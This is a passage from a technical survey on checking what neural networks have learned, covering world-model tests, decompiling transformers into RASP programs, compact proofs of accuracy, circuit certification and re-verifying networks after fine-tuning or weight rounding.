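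The researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each sequence gives a start, a destination and a series of turns, so the correct automaton comes from the street map, which has 4,580 intersections. They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks through the city.

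| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression: pairs correctly treated as the same | Distinction: real differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Almost 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest after random changes | Almost 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | Almost 100% | 50% | Almost 100% |

All three models found valid routes for at least 96% of new journeys, but two of them handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal turns, it completed only 69% of its journeys. With 10% replaced, it completed 8%. The random-walk model still completed 97% when they replaced half of its turns.

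Training on shortest routes does little to raise the probability of a legal but roundabout turn above 1%, which may partly explain the shortest-route model's poor distinction score. The training data are a less plausible explanation for its poor compression score, because the shortest way to finish a journey from a given corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

A transformer trained on randomly generated games of Othello did much better, scoring well on both tests, while one trained on championship games scored poorly. The championship games may have included too few of the unusual positions that would have forced the model to learn the full rules.

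Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, GPT-4 treated the two sets as equivalent only 21% of the time. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 40% on this test, although their table gives Qwen 1.5 (110B) a score of 53%. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

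These tests require a correct automaton. A low score shows that the model doesn't match the automaton, but a perfect score would be good evidence of a match rather than proof, because the tests only sample pairs of sequences.

### Turning a transformer into a program

The theory in the previous section suggests that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) looked for such programs inside trained transformers.

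They begin by translating the whole transformer into D-RASP, a version of RASP they designed for this purpose. The main obstacle is layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers at each position according to how spread out they are. This spread is different for every input. The researchers assume that a fixed scale would give almost the same outputs:

(x − mean) / spread × γ + β → (x − mean) × γ′ + β

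γ and β are weights the transformer learned, and γ′ is the new fixed scale. The researchers prove that the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the transformer if this replacement changes nothing.

The replacement helps because each layer of a transformer adds to a running total at each position. With a fixed scale, the translation can separate this total into parts that come from tokens, positions and earlier layers. An attention score compares the totals at two positions. If each total has a token part and a position part, the score splits into four terms (token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position), and each term becomes a line of the program.

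Later layers combine all the parts that earlier layers produced, so the number of lines in the extracted program grows exponentially with the number of layers. For one task, a transformer with one layer of four attention heads became a program of 56 lines, while one with four such layers became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

To shorten the program, the researchers give each connection a switch. Turning a switch off replaces the information the connection would have carried with a constant. They then train the switches to turn off as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original. They remove connections in large groups first and expand only the groups that remain, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

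The last step is to try to replace each remaining operation with a simple one from a library, such as "find the previous position" or "find a matching token". This worked for about a third of the operations that direct attention and about a fifth of the feed-forward operations. Someone has to interpret the rest by looking at which inputs produce which outputs.

Both transformers in the example had learned to find the most common symbol in a string, and both programs shrank to the same three lines. These lines calculate the proportion of each symbol and output the most frequent one.

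Another program copies lists in which every number is different. Given 14, 23, 6, 9, it first records the previous number at each position. To continue after 23, it finds the position where the previous number was 23 and outputs the number there, which is 6.

We can see from this program where the rule should stop working. In the list 14, 23, 6, 23, 9, 6 follows the first 23 and 9 follows the second, and the program has no way to choose between them. A Soar rule includes this kind of limit in its conditions, but we can't normally read it from a network's weights.

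### Which transformers became programs?

The researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept a model that generalised as well as possible to the longer inputs. These were the results for those models:

| Type of task | Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Became a short program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
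| Simple formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

None of the models that failed to generalise was converted into a short program. The three algorithmic tasks on which models failed were addition, parity and copying strings with repeated symbols, as the theory would predict.

Five models generalised but could not be converted into programs, because holding the scale in layer normalisation constant changed their outputs too much. One of them recognised brackets nested up to three levels deep. The method worked for models that handled two, four and 12 levels, so the three-level failure probably reflects what that model had learned rather than the difficulty of the task.

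Another of the five recognised a language equivalent to the flip-flop task. It got every test string right, including those three times as long as its training strings, although this task has no C-RASP program. The researchers say they didn't design especially hard test strings for it. The failure to find a program may therefore be better evidence than the perfect score of whether the network learned a general rule.

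The networks that can be converted into programs aren't always the ones that generalise. Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers to find the majority symbol in each of three interleaved strings. None generalised, but two could be converted into programs. On a copying task, all ten generalised, but only seven could be converted.

The researchers also studied six models that were almost perfect on inputs up to length 50 but failed on much longer ones. When they required a program to match each model only up to length 50, the method found one for three of the six. The other three may use more complicated rules even on inputs they get right, or they may use short programs that this method can't recover.

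The method counts as successful if the program matches the transformer on at least 90% of random test inputs, where a match requires every output token to be the same. On average, the final programs matched on 95% of inputs.

The full translation can be exact but is far too long to read. The equivalence theorem doesn't apply to the short program, which is readable but only approximately matches the transformer.

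### What 99% fidelity is worth

A proof about an extracted program is a proof about the network only if the two agree on every input that the proof covers.

Suppose we extract a program from a network that adds ten-digit numbers, and we prove that the program is always correct. If the program and the network agree on 99% of all possible pairs of numbers, the network must be wrong on the other 1%, because each sum has only one correct answer. That is about 10^18 errors across the 10^20 possible pairs.

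We could have estimated this error rate by comparing the network's answers with a calculator's. We learn nothing more about how often the network is right by proving the program correct. If the program were also wrong on 1% of pairs, we would know only that the network's error rate is between 0% and 2%.

The disagreements may also be concentrated on one kind of input. The parity network described earlier could be wrong about every string with an unusual number of 1s, and the two-state parity automaton would still agree with it on about 99.8% of random strings.

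It also matters whether the 99% refers to single digits or whole answers, because small error rates compound over a long answer. It is therefore sensible to require every token to match.

We can show that an extracted program matches the network exactly if there are few enough inputs to run both on all of them, or if the network is designed to be converted exactly into a program, as a Transformer Program is. Otherwise, we need a bound on how much the parts missing from the explanation can change the network's output, which the next section covers.

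An extracted program that only approximates the network can still be useful for finding the network's mistakes, because it just has to suggest which inputs to check. If the program gives a wrong answer, we can run the network on the same input and see whether it makes the same mistake.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

Evidence that a network works in the same way as a program is another reason to expect the two to agree on new inputs. Researchers look for this evidence by changing the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

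Suppose we think some of an adder's activations represent the carry from the ones column. We run the network on 14 + 12, which has no carry, and on 15 + 17, which does. We then copy the supposed carry activations from the second run into the first. If we're right, the network should now answer 36 instead of 26, because it adds an extra 1 in the tens column.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory of such tests, partly to help researchers avoid "just-so" stories about how networks work. The tests provide stronger evidence than comparing outputs because they examine the network's intermediate steps, but several different explanations can pass them.

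Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is true but not both, and another is to check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" holds.

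The network was small enough for the researchers to search it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit in about 536 ways on average, each a different combination of logical operations.

They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms but found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to the network's activations, and all 159 passed every test that involved changing the activations. Each algorithm had at least one perfect match.

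The median number of explanations, counted as interpreted circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000 when each hidden layer grew from two units to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about alignment maps, which translate a network's activations into the steps of an algorithm. If these maps can be arbitrarily complex, then under assumptions the researchers consider reasonable, we can match any network to any algorithm. Intuitively, a powerful enough map could compute the algorithm itself, so a successful match would tell us little about the network.

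More complicated maps between a network and a rule give more accurate matches, but we have no principled way to decide how complicated is too complicated. Most researchers avoid this problem by using only linear maps, because they think networks represent information in a roughly linear way. Sutter and colleagues argue that their tests therefore depend on this assumption.

### Does it matter which explanation is right?

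Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, and is good enough if it lets us predict or control what the network does. This seems right for XOR on true-or-false inputs. We can check the network on all four possible inputs, so it makes no difference which combination of operations it uses.

Which algorithm the network uses matters if we want to predict its untested behaviour, because two algorithms that pass the same tests may differ on longer inputs, like "plus" and "quus". Showing that one of them is correct at every length wouldn't tell us how the network behaves unless we could also rule out that it uses the other.

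Choosing the simplest explanation didn't leave a single candidate in the XOR experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for the whole network or require evidence that anything it leaves out has no effect.

Small networks trained on one simple task may also have unusually many valid explanations. The number of explanations fell when the researchers trained the same network on up to four tasks at once. But in a larger network, with two hidden layers of 128 units and trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

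The RASP results are more encouraging. When Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers to find the most common symbol, the method removed different connections from different transformers, leaving seven distinct structures. All seven simplified to the same program, so at least some of the structural differences are in where a network carries out a step, not which algorithm it uses. But on the copying task where only seven of the ten transformers were converted to programs, those seven yielded four different programs.

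Another approach is to test whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by changing parts that don't seem to affect the task, then compare the networks' internal representations. If two networks use the same algorithm, the second network's representations should be about as similar to those of the first network's variants as the first network's own representations are.

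Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They turned each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. Their method could tell all six algorithms apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

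If this works more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply their explanation to a larger one. But two networks can use the same algorithm without being equally reliable. Sun and Toneva report that all the transformers in this test were at least 96% accurate, so some could have gotten as many as one list in 25 wrong while using an algorithm that is always right.

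## Can an explanation of a network's internals be turned into a proof?

An explanation of a network almost always leaves something out. It might describe how the network finds the largest number in a list but omit thousands of small weights that don't seem to matter. To turn the explanation into a proof, we have to work out how much error the omitted parts could cause in the worst case.

Running the network on every input proves how accurate it is without any explanation of its internals, but this usually takes far too long. A compact proof uses what researchers know about the internals to get a guarantee in much less time. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this was possible.

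The researchers chose a task small enough that they could run the network on every possible input and compare its true accuracy with the accuracy they could prove. A one-layer transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest, which gives 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. They trained 151 networks, which got 99.92% of inputs right on average.

### How the network finds the largest number

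The transformer has one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The head attends more to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to.

Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the list 50, 48, 30, 12, the 50 gets about 92% of the attention and the 48 gets nearly all the rest. The network scores each of the 64 possible answers and returns the highest-scoring one. When all the attention goes to one number, that number's score is on average about 22 points above the others, so in this list the score for 50 is roughly 18 points above the score for 48.

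The list 50, 49, 49, 49 is much closer. The 50 gets 53% of the attention and the three 49s share 47%, so 50 wins by only about 1.5 points.

The explanation ignores two small effects. The order of the numbers slightly changes the attention, and the last number also affects the scores directly, without passing through the attention head. The direct effect is typically about 2.5 points, which could change the network's answer for the input 50, 49, 49, 49 if it favoured 49. The order seems to matter even less. Removing its effect on attention changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

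Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7. This rarely matters, because all four numbers are that small in only one list in 7,000.

### A program that returns a lower bound

Gross and colleagues' theorems all have the same form:

for every set of weights M, C(M) ≤ the accuracy of the network with weights M

C is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The researchers first prove that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, then run C on a particular network. If C returns 0.95, the network gets at least 95% of inputs right. The complete proof is the mathematical argument plus a record of the run, so its length depends mainly on how many operations C performs.

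A program that always returns 0 satisfies the theorem but is useless, and one that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy but takes too long. The explanation helps researchers write a program that is faster than running every input and returns a number closer to the exact accuracy than 0.

C doesn't assume that the explanation is true. If we ran it on a network that found the largest number in some other way, it would probably return a low value, but never one that was too high. The sound verifiers described earlier share this property.

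Researchers often test explanations by replacing the unexplained parts of a network with zeros or averages. C instead replaces them with the most harmful values they could have. For example, it can calculate the most harm the last number in a list could do through its direct effect, then assume that much harm for every list.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The most successful compact proof is called cubic because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here. It relies on attention taking a weighted average. Suppose a list's largest number is 50, its last is 40, and the other two are 30 and 12. C checks lists that contain only 50, 40 and one other number, such as 30 or 12. If the network gets all of these right, it must also be right when 30 and 12 appear together, because averaging two harmless effects can't produce a harmful one.

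There are at most 64^3 = 262,144 choices of three numbers. C also assumes the worst order for each choice and calculates the parts of the network separately so it can reuse the results.

Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every choice of three numbers. A number far below the largest gets so little attention that C can group it with other small numbers and treat each as having the most harmful effect of any in the group.

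This saves time, but C may add worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose one part of the network contributes 10 points when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, and another part does the opposite. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. The second part may also depend slightly on a third number, so trying every combination would take too long. Instead, C can add the second part's average for odd and for even numbers to the first part before taking the minimum. It then needs a worst-case bound only for the small variation that remains. This trick raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

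These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on the direct effect | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input. It does not cover about 787,000 lists, but the average network gets only about 13,000 lists wrong, so the network answers around 98% of the uncovered lists correctly.

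Compact proofs are more useful for longer lists. There are about 10^36 possible lists of 20 numbers, and running a network on all of them would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic method proved an average accuracy of 88.4% for such networks in under two minutes. But each network takes lists of one fixed length, so the proof doesn't cover lists of 21 numbers.

Testing one of these networks on 10,000 random lists would usually give a lower bound above 88.4% at 95% confidence. But the proof doesn't depend on chance, and C can also determine whether the proof covers a particular list. This is useful if someone might choose inputs to make the network fail.

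Gross and colleagues also measure how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers it treats as unknown. Running every input leaves about a billion unknowns, because each of the 64 scores for each list counts separately. The cubic proof has about 16,000, and most of the sub-cubic ones have between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs generally have fewer unknowns, which suggests they require more understanding of the network.

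### Why small errors make bounds useless

The attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights. In their product, the tendency to attend to larger numbers is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern. C can therefore multiply the tables, keep only that pattern and lose very little.

Multiplying the tables takes time, so Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each table first. The error they then had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy worthless.

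This happens because the effect of an error depends on its direction. In the worst case, the error in each table points in exactly the direction that the next table magnifies most. The real errors probably point in mostly unrelated directions, but without a proof of this, C has to cover the worst case.

As a simpler example, suppose we add 100 numbers, each wrong by either +1 or −1. The total could be wrong by 100, but if the signs are unrelated, it will usually be wrong by about 10. To prove that the error is small, we'd have to look at the individual signs, which a compact proof is supposed to avoid.

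In the last row of the table, C used a general bound on the last number's direct effect that made little use of its structure. With that bound, C could prove the network correct on only about 57 of the 16.8 million lists.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up in a real network. If they're right, better interpretability research won't always lead to a shorter proof.

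### Adding numbers on a clock

Most transformers also have feed-forward layers, whose ReLUs are hard to summarise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies such a layer in networks that add two numbers from 0 to 58 and return the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. This task doesn't need a compact proof, because there are only 3,481 pairs and the trained networks get them all right, but the researchers wanted to know whether they could bound the layer's error without trying every pair.

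The network represents numbers as positions on a clock with 59 hours. Averaging two positions gives a point whose angle is half the sum of their angles, and the feed-forward layer then doubles this angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every input, but they hadn't explained how the layer did it.

Yip and colleagues found that the layer's 512 ReLUs act like the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. The exact area is:

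∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

Here a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, and k determines how many times the numbers wrap around the clock. The result is largest when c is the correct remainder. In the main network, different groups of ReLUs do this for four values of k.

This explanation leads to a short proof. The relevant curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so at a distance d from the point where a rectangle touches the curve, the rectangle and the curve differ by at most 2d. Adding up these differences takes one pass through the ReLUs and gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c.

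The guaranteed error was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. These figures leave out the linear part of each ReLU, which is easy to handle separately. Most of the gap comes from rectangles that are too high in some places and too low in others. Their errors partly cancel, but the researchers had no fast way to calculate how much.

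The bound doesn't prove that the network adds correctly. For any one value of k, the correct answer scores less than 1% higher than the closest wrong answer. The network can separate them by combining several values of k, but a possible error of 50% is still far too large to guarantee that the correct answer scores highest.

The researchers also found that the earlier explanation was incomplete. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, their average is at the centre, where there is no angle to double. The network still gets these sums right because each ReLU also carries a weaker signal at twice its main frequency, and this signal helps most when the main one disappears.

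### When a proof fails

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. In its main task, a network receives two reorderings of five objects, out of 120 possible reorderings, and has to return the result of doing one after the other.

According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), such a network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the setup but concluded instead that the ReLUs respond to sets of related reorderings, such as all those that move the first object to third place. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this disagreement to argue that the field needs better ways to choose between explanations.

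Wu and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer's score is above the others in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that this lead could shrink in the real network.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which some of the lead must remain.

For example, if the correct answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and that lead can shrink by at most 3 points in the real network, the real network must also give the correct answer.

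The researchers trained 100 networks, which were essentially always right. With the explanation based on related sets, the method proved only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%. The explanation based on matrices didn't yield a useful bound either, because it doesn't specify how the ReLUs multiply the matrices.

They then developed an explanation that combines the two. Each network learns small sets of vectors that the reorderings shuffle among themselves, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This makes the idealised network so symmetrical that running it once checks all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair.

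For about half of the networks, though, the new explanation also gave a bound of 0%. These failed proofs exposed a problem with the explanation. The networks gave the right answers, but when the researchers examined them, many turned out not to work as the researchers had described. In some, a vector that should have been the same across a group of ReLUs varied. In others, some of the expected ReLUs were missing.

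But an explanation can be true even when the proof fails. All the networks had the pattern of related sets. The explanation may have left too much undetermined, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of it into a program may have been too pessimistic.

Tests that change a network's activations have a different weakness, which is that they can support a false explanation. Wu and colleagues took the tests that had supported the explanation based on related sets and ran them on a network for which that explanation couldn't be true, and the results still supported it. A tight proof would have been much stronger evidence.

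*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) offers another way to check an explanation, by testing it against a list of axioms that a good explanation should satisfy. It confirms an earlier explanation of a network that adds numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. However, its checks sometimes group a network's continuous values into a few categories, which limits what they can establish about the network's internals.

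### Certifying part of a network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses existing verifiers to prove that a circuit (a part of a network) agrees with the whole network. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's on a sample of inputs, but the outputs could still diverge on a slightly different input.

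Hadad and colleagues turn this comparison into an ordinary verification problem. They join a copy of the circuit to the original network, so that the combined network feeds the same image to both and outputs both sets of scores. A verifier then tries to prove that the two sets differ by at most a chosen limit for every image in a region, such as all images within a small distance of a given photograph.

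They also consider a version in which the rest of the network isn't fixed at constant values. The circuit receives one image and the original network receives another, which can be any image from the region. The original network's activations replace the missing parts of the circuit. The verifier must prove that, whatever those activations are, the circuit's output stays close to what the whole network would produce for the circuit's own image.

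Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two true-or-false inputs, p and q, and six components:

- Component 1 outputs q.
- Components 2 and 3 output p.
- Components 4 and 5 output p XOR q.
- Component 6 always outputs false.

The network combines all six outputs with XOR. Two identical outputs cancel, so its final answer is always q. The table shows four kinds of minimal circuit:

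| Kind of minimality | What must be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | 1 |

We can reduce the circuit with components 1, 2 and 3 to component 1 alone by removing both 2 and 3. The circuit seems to need all three because removing only 2 or only 3 leaves an unwanted p.

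Circuits that meet stronger definitions of minimality generally take longer to find. For a network with 1,000 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about ten checks. Trying to remove components one at a time until none can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but this could take around 500,000 checks, and each check may require a full run of the verifier.

The search is easier if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, because every locally minimal circuit is then also subset-minimal. The XOR network doesn't have this property, since component 1 works alone but not together with component 2.

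Hadad and colleagues tested their method on standard image networks with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. The method produced circuits with proofs that they agree with the full network across whole regions of inputs. They report that even infinitesimal changes to the input could break circuits found by sampling, which suggests that a good match on sample images can be very fragile.

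### Agreement is not correctness

A certified circuit copies the network's mistakes, just as an extracted rule with perfect fidelity does. Gross and colleagues' theorem instead compares the network's output with the true largest number, so it proves correctness and not just agreement with the network.

We could combine the two kinds of proof. Suppose we prove that a circuit always scores the right label at least 2 points above any other, and that each of its scores is always within 0.5 of the network's. The network's score for the right label is then at most 0.5 lower than the circuit's, and its score for any other label is at most 0.5 higher, so the network also scores the right label highest, by at least 1 point.

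However, the verifier has to analyse the whole network to prove that the circuit agrees with it. Someone who only wants to know that the label is right could have the verifier prove that directly, so the circuit is mainly useful for understanding how the network reaches its answer. Certifying the circuit also doesn't solve the difficulty solvers have with large networks, because the combined network is even larger than the original.

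### Assuming independence instead of the worst case

Many of the weak bounds above come from assuming the worst about whatever the explanation doesn't cover. The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' work, has proposed a different approach. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu suggest treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. They call the result a heuristic argument, and it gives an estimate rather than a bound.

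For two quantities x and y, the exact relationship is:

average of xy = average of x × average of y + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures how much x and y tend to rise and fall together. A heuristic argument sets it to zero by default and changes the estimate if someone points out a connection. In the earlier example with 100 errors, this gives a typical total of 10 instead of a worst case of 100. Gross and colleagues suggest that heuristic arguments might therefore solve the problem of accumulating errors.

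They could also estimate failures that are too rare to find by testing. Take the ten-digit adder from earlier, which fails only when a carry runs from the last column to the first. For random numbers, the last column produces a carry 45% of the time, and each of the other nine columns passes it on only if its digits sum to 9, which happens 10% of the time. Treating the columns as independent gives:

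0.45 × 0.1^9 = 4.5 × 10^−10

This is the same one-in-two-billion failure rate as before, found without running any tests. It is exact here because the digits of random numbers really are independent.

The main drawback is that nothing guarantees the estimate when the assumption is wrong. Suppose someone checks a subtraction by adding the result back, as in 3,141,592,654 + 6,858,407,346 = 10,000,000,000. The last column sums to 10 and every other column sums to 9, so the adder fails. If all its users only ran checks like this one, it would fail every time, but the estimate would still be one in two billion. A bound that holds for every input can't go wrong in this way. Someone who wanted to hide a fault could also look for connections that a heuristic argument would miss.

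Early experiments had mixed results. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, tested ways to estimate how often small transformers would produce particular unlikely tokens. One kind of method extrapolated from the usual distribution of the model's activations, which is closer to a heuristic argument. Another searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected the estimate for that selection. Both were more accurate than ordinary random sampling, but searching for inputs worked best.

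### Could this work for large models?

The strongest argument for trying is that the length of a compact proof doesn't have to grow with the number of inputs. The proof for lists of 20 numbers was short even though no one could test every such list. Researchers can also reuse a proof method: Gross and colleagues ran theirs on 151 networks, and then on 604 more that took longer lists or lists with more possible values, without explaining each network from the beginning.

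But someone has to write a new method for each kind of task, which would be impractical for a language model that does thousands of different tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate this step. A crosscoder is an additional network that describes a model's activations in many layers using one shared list of features. The paper shows how to convert any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes.

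The proof moves through the model one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the error bound exceeds 10 after ten layers. With current crosscoders, the method gives useful bounds within a single feed-forward layer but not for a whole model.

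Much of the new error comes from features that interact. If one feature contributes 3 to a ReLU and another contributes −3, the ReLU outputs 0, but treating the features separately would give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) = 3. To keep the proof short, the paper uses only the largest feature at each ReLU and counts the others as errors. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature makes up only about 30% of the total size of the contributions.

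Penalizing interactions while training crosscoders on a story-writing model with 33 million weights raised the largest feature's share to 60%, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder described the model. In one layer, with a stronger penalty, the largest features alone kept 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. The trade-off between reducing interactions and describing the model well was similar for models across three orders of magnitude in size.

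Even so, the descriptions are far from complete. With every feature included, they recovered more than 90% of the first layer's contribution to the model's performance but only 13% of the last layer's. Any proof based on these descriptions, whatever its method, has to count the missing part as error.

AI systems could help write the proofs, as GPT-6 Astra did for Papazov and colleagues' finite-state machines. That would reduce the manual work, but it wouldn't fill gaps in an explanation. Gross and colleagues argue that proving things about networks is hard because we don't understand the networks well enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue for using compact proofs to judge explanations, but acknowledge that no one knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

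We also have to choose what to prove. The crosscoder method is meant to bound a language model's average loss on its training data, but as we saw earlier, a model can have a low average loss and still get every sum wrong. It might be better to prove that the model correctly performs a narrow, clearly specified task, such as addition. We'd then need to explain only the parts of the model that affect its sums, but we'd also have to prove that the rest of the model can't interfere.

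## Does a guarantee survive further training, and can training itself be certified?

Each proof so far applies to one fixed set of weights. But developers often change a network after training it, for example by fine-tuning it on new data, rounding its weights to save memory, or removing weights that seem unimportant. A proof about the old weights doesn't automatically hold for the new ones.

### A new rule and a changed weight

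When a Soar agent learns, it adds a separate rule to its memory and leaves the older rules unchanged. Someone can read the new rule on its own, or delete it.

The new rule can still affect what the old ones do. It produces its result in one step, so the agent no longer enters the substate where it used to work out the answer, and the rules that would have fired there don't fire. If the new rule is over-general, it can also pass a false fact to older rules that are correct. But it can only start such a chain of effects in situations that match its conditions, so we know which situations to check.

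Training a network on one example can change its output on other inputs, so an update can break a property that was proved earlier. Consider a network with one weight, y = w × x, where w = 1. We can prove that y is at most 2.5 whenever x is between 0 and 2, because y is at most 2 in that range. Now we train the network on a new example, where input 4 should give 6. The network gives 4, so if the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (4 − 6) × 4 = −8. A step size of 1/16 raises w to 1.5, which fits the new example exactly. But input 2 now gives 3, which violates the bound of 2.5, even though the new example was outside the range the bound covers.

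A network with more weights has more ways to fit the new example without changing its outputs on other inputs, but an ordinary update includes no test of whether those outputs have changed.

### How large a change can a proof survive?

In the example, the proof had some slack. The output could reach 2 and the limit was 2.5, so w could have risen to 1.25 without breaking the property. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, proved a general version of this for changes to a network's last layer. For a property that requires some combination of the outputs to be at least zero, the old proof still works if:

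size of the change ≤ margin / (size of the combination × largest input to the last layer)

The margin is how far the verifier's lower bound was above zero. Each size is the square root of a sum of squares. For the one-weight network, the margin is 0.5, the combination has size 1 and the largest input is 2, so the limit is 0.25. A change within the limit doesn't require running the verifier again.

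For larger changes, or changes to other layers, Ugare and colleagues built a tool called IVAN, which uses the old proof to help verify the new network. Branch and bound splits the problem into a tree of cases, and stops splitting a case once the verifier can settle it. If the new network is similar, the same final cases will probably be easy to settle again, so IVAN starts from them, after removing splits that didn't help much. If the verifier can no longer settle a case, IVAN splits it further, giving priority to the ReLUs whose splits improved the bounds most in the old proof.

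The old proof only guides the search, so IVAN's answer is as reliable as a fresh run's, however much the weights have changed. What a large change can cost is time. These are the results for five image classifiers with between 512 and 9,508 ReLUs:

| Change to the weights | Speed compared with starting again |
|---|---|
| Rounded to 16 bits | 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
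| Random changes of 2% to every weight | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
| Random changes of 5% | 0.6 to 1.6 times |
| Random changes of 10% | 0.6 to 1.05 times |

With 10% changes, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. It helped most on properties that were hard to prove. In the best case, it cut a tree of 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 76 seconds to under two seconds. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the average speedup after rounding was 3.8 times.

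### Reusing part of a proof

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) introduced an earlier method that reuses pieces of a proof, called templates. The method made verification up to 4.1 times as fast for networks with rounded or removed weights.

A template gives a range for each number at some middle layer, and a proof that any numbers within those ranges lead to a safe output. To check a new property, the verifier calculates the ranges up to that layer. If they fall inside the template, it can stop there. If the later layers change, the template needs a new proof, but many properties can then share it.

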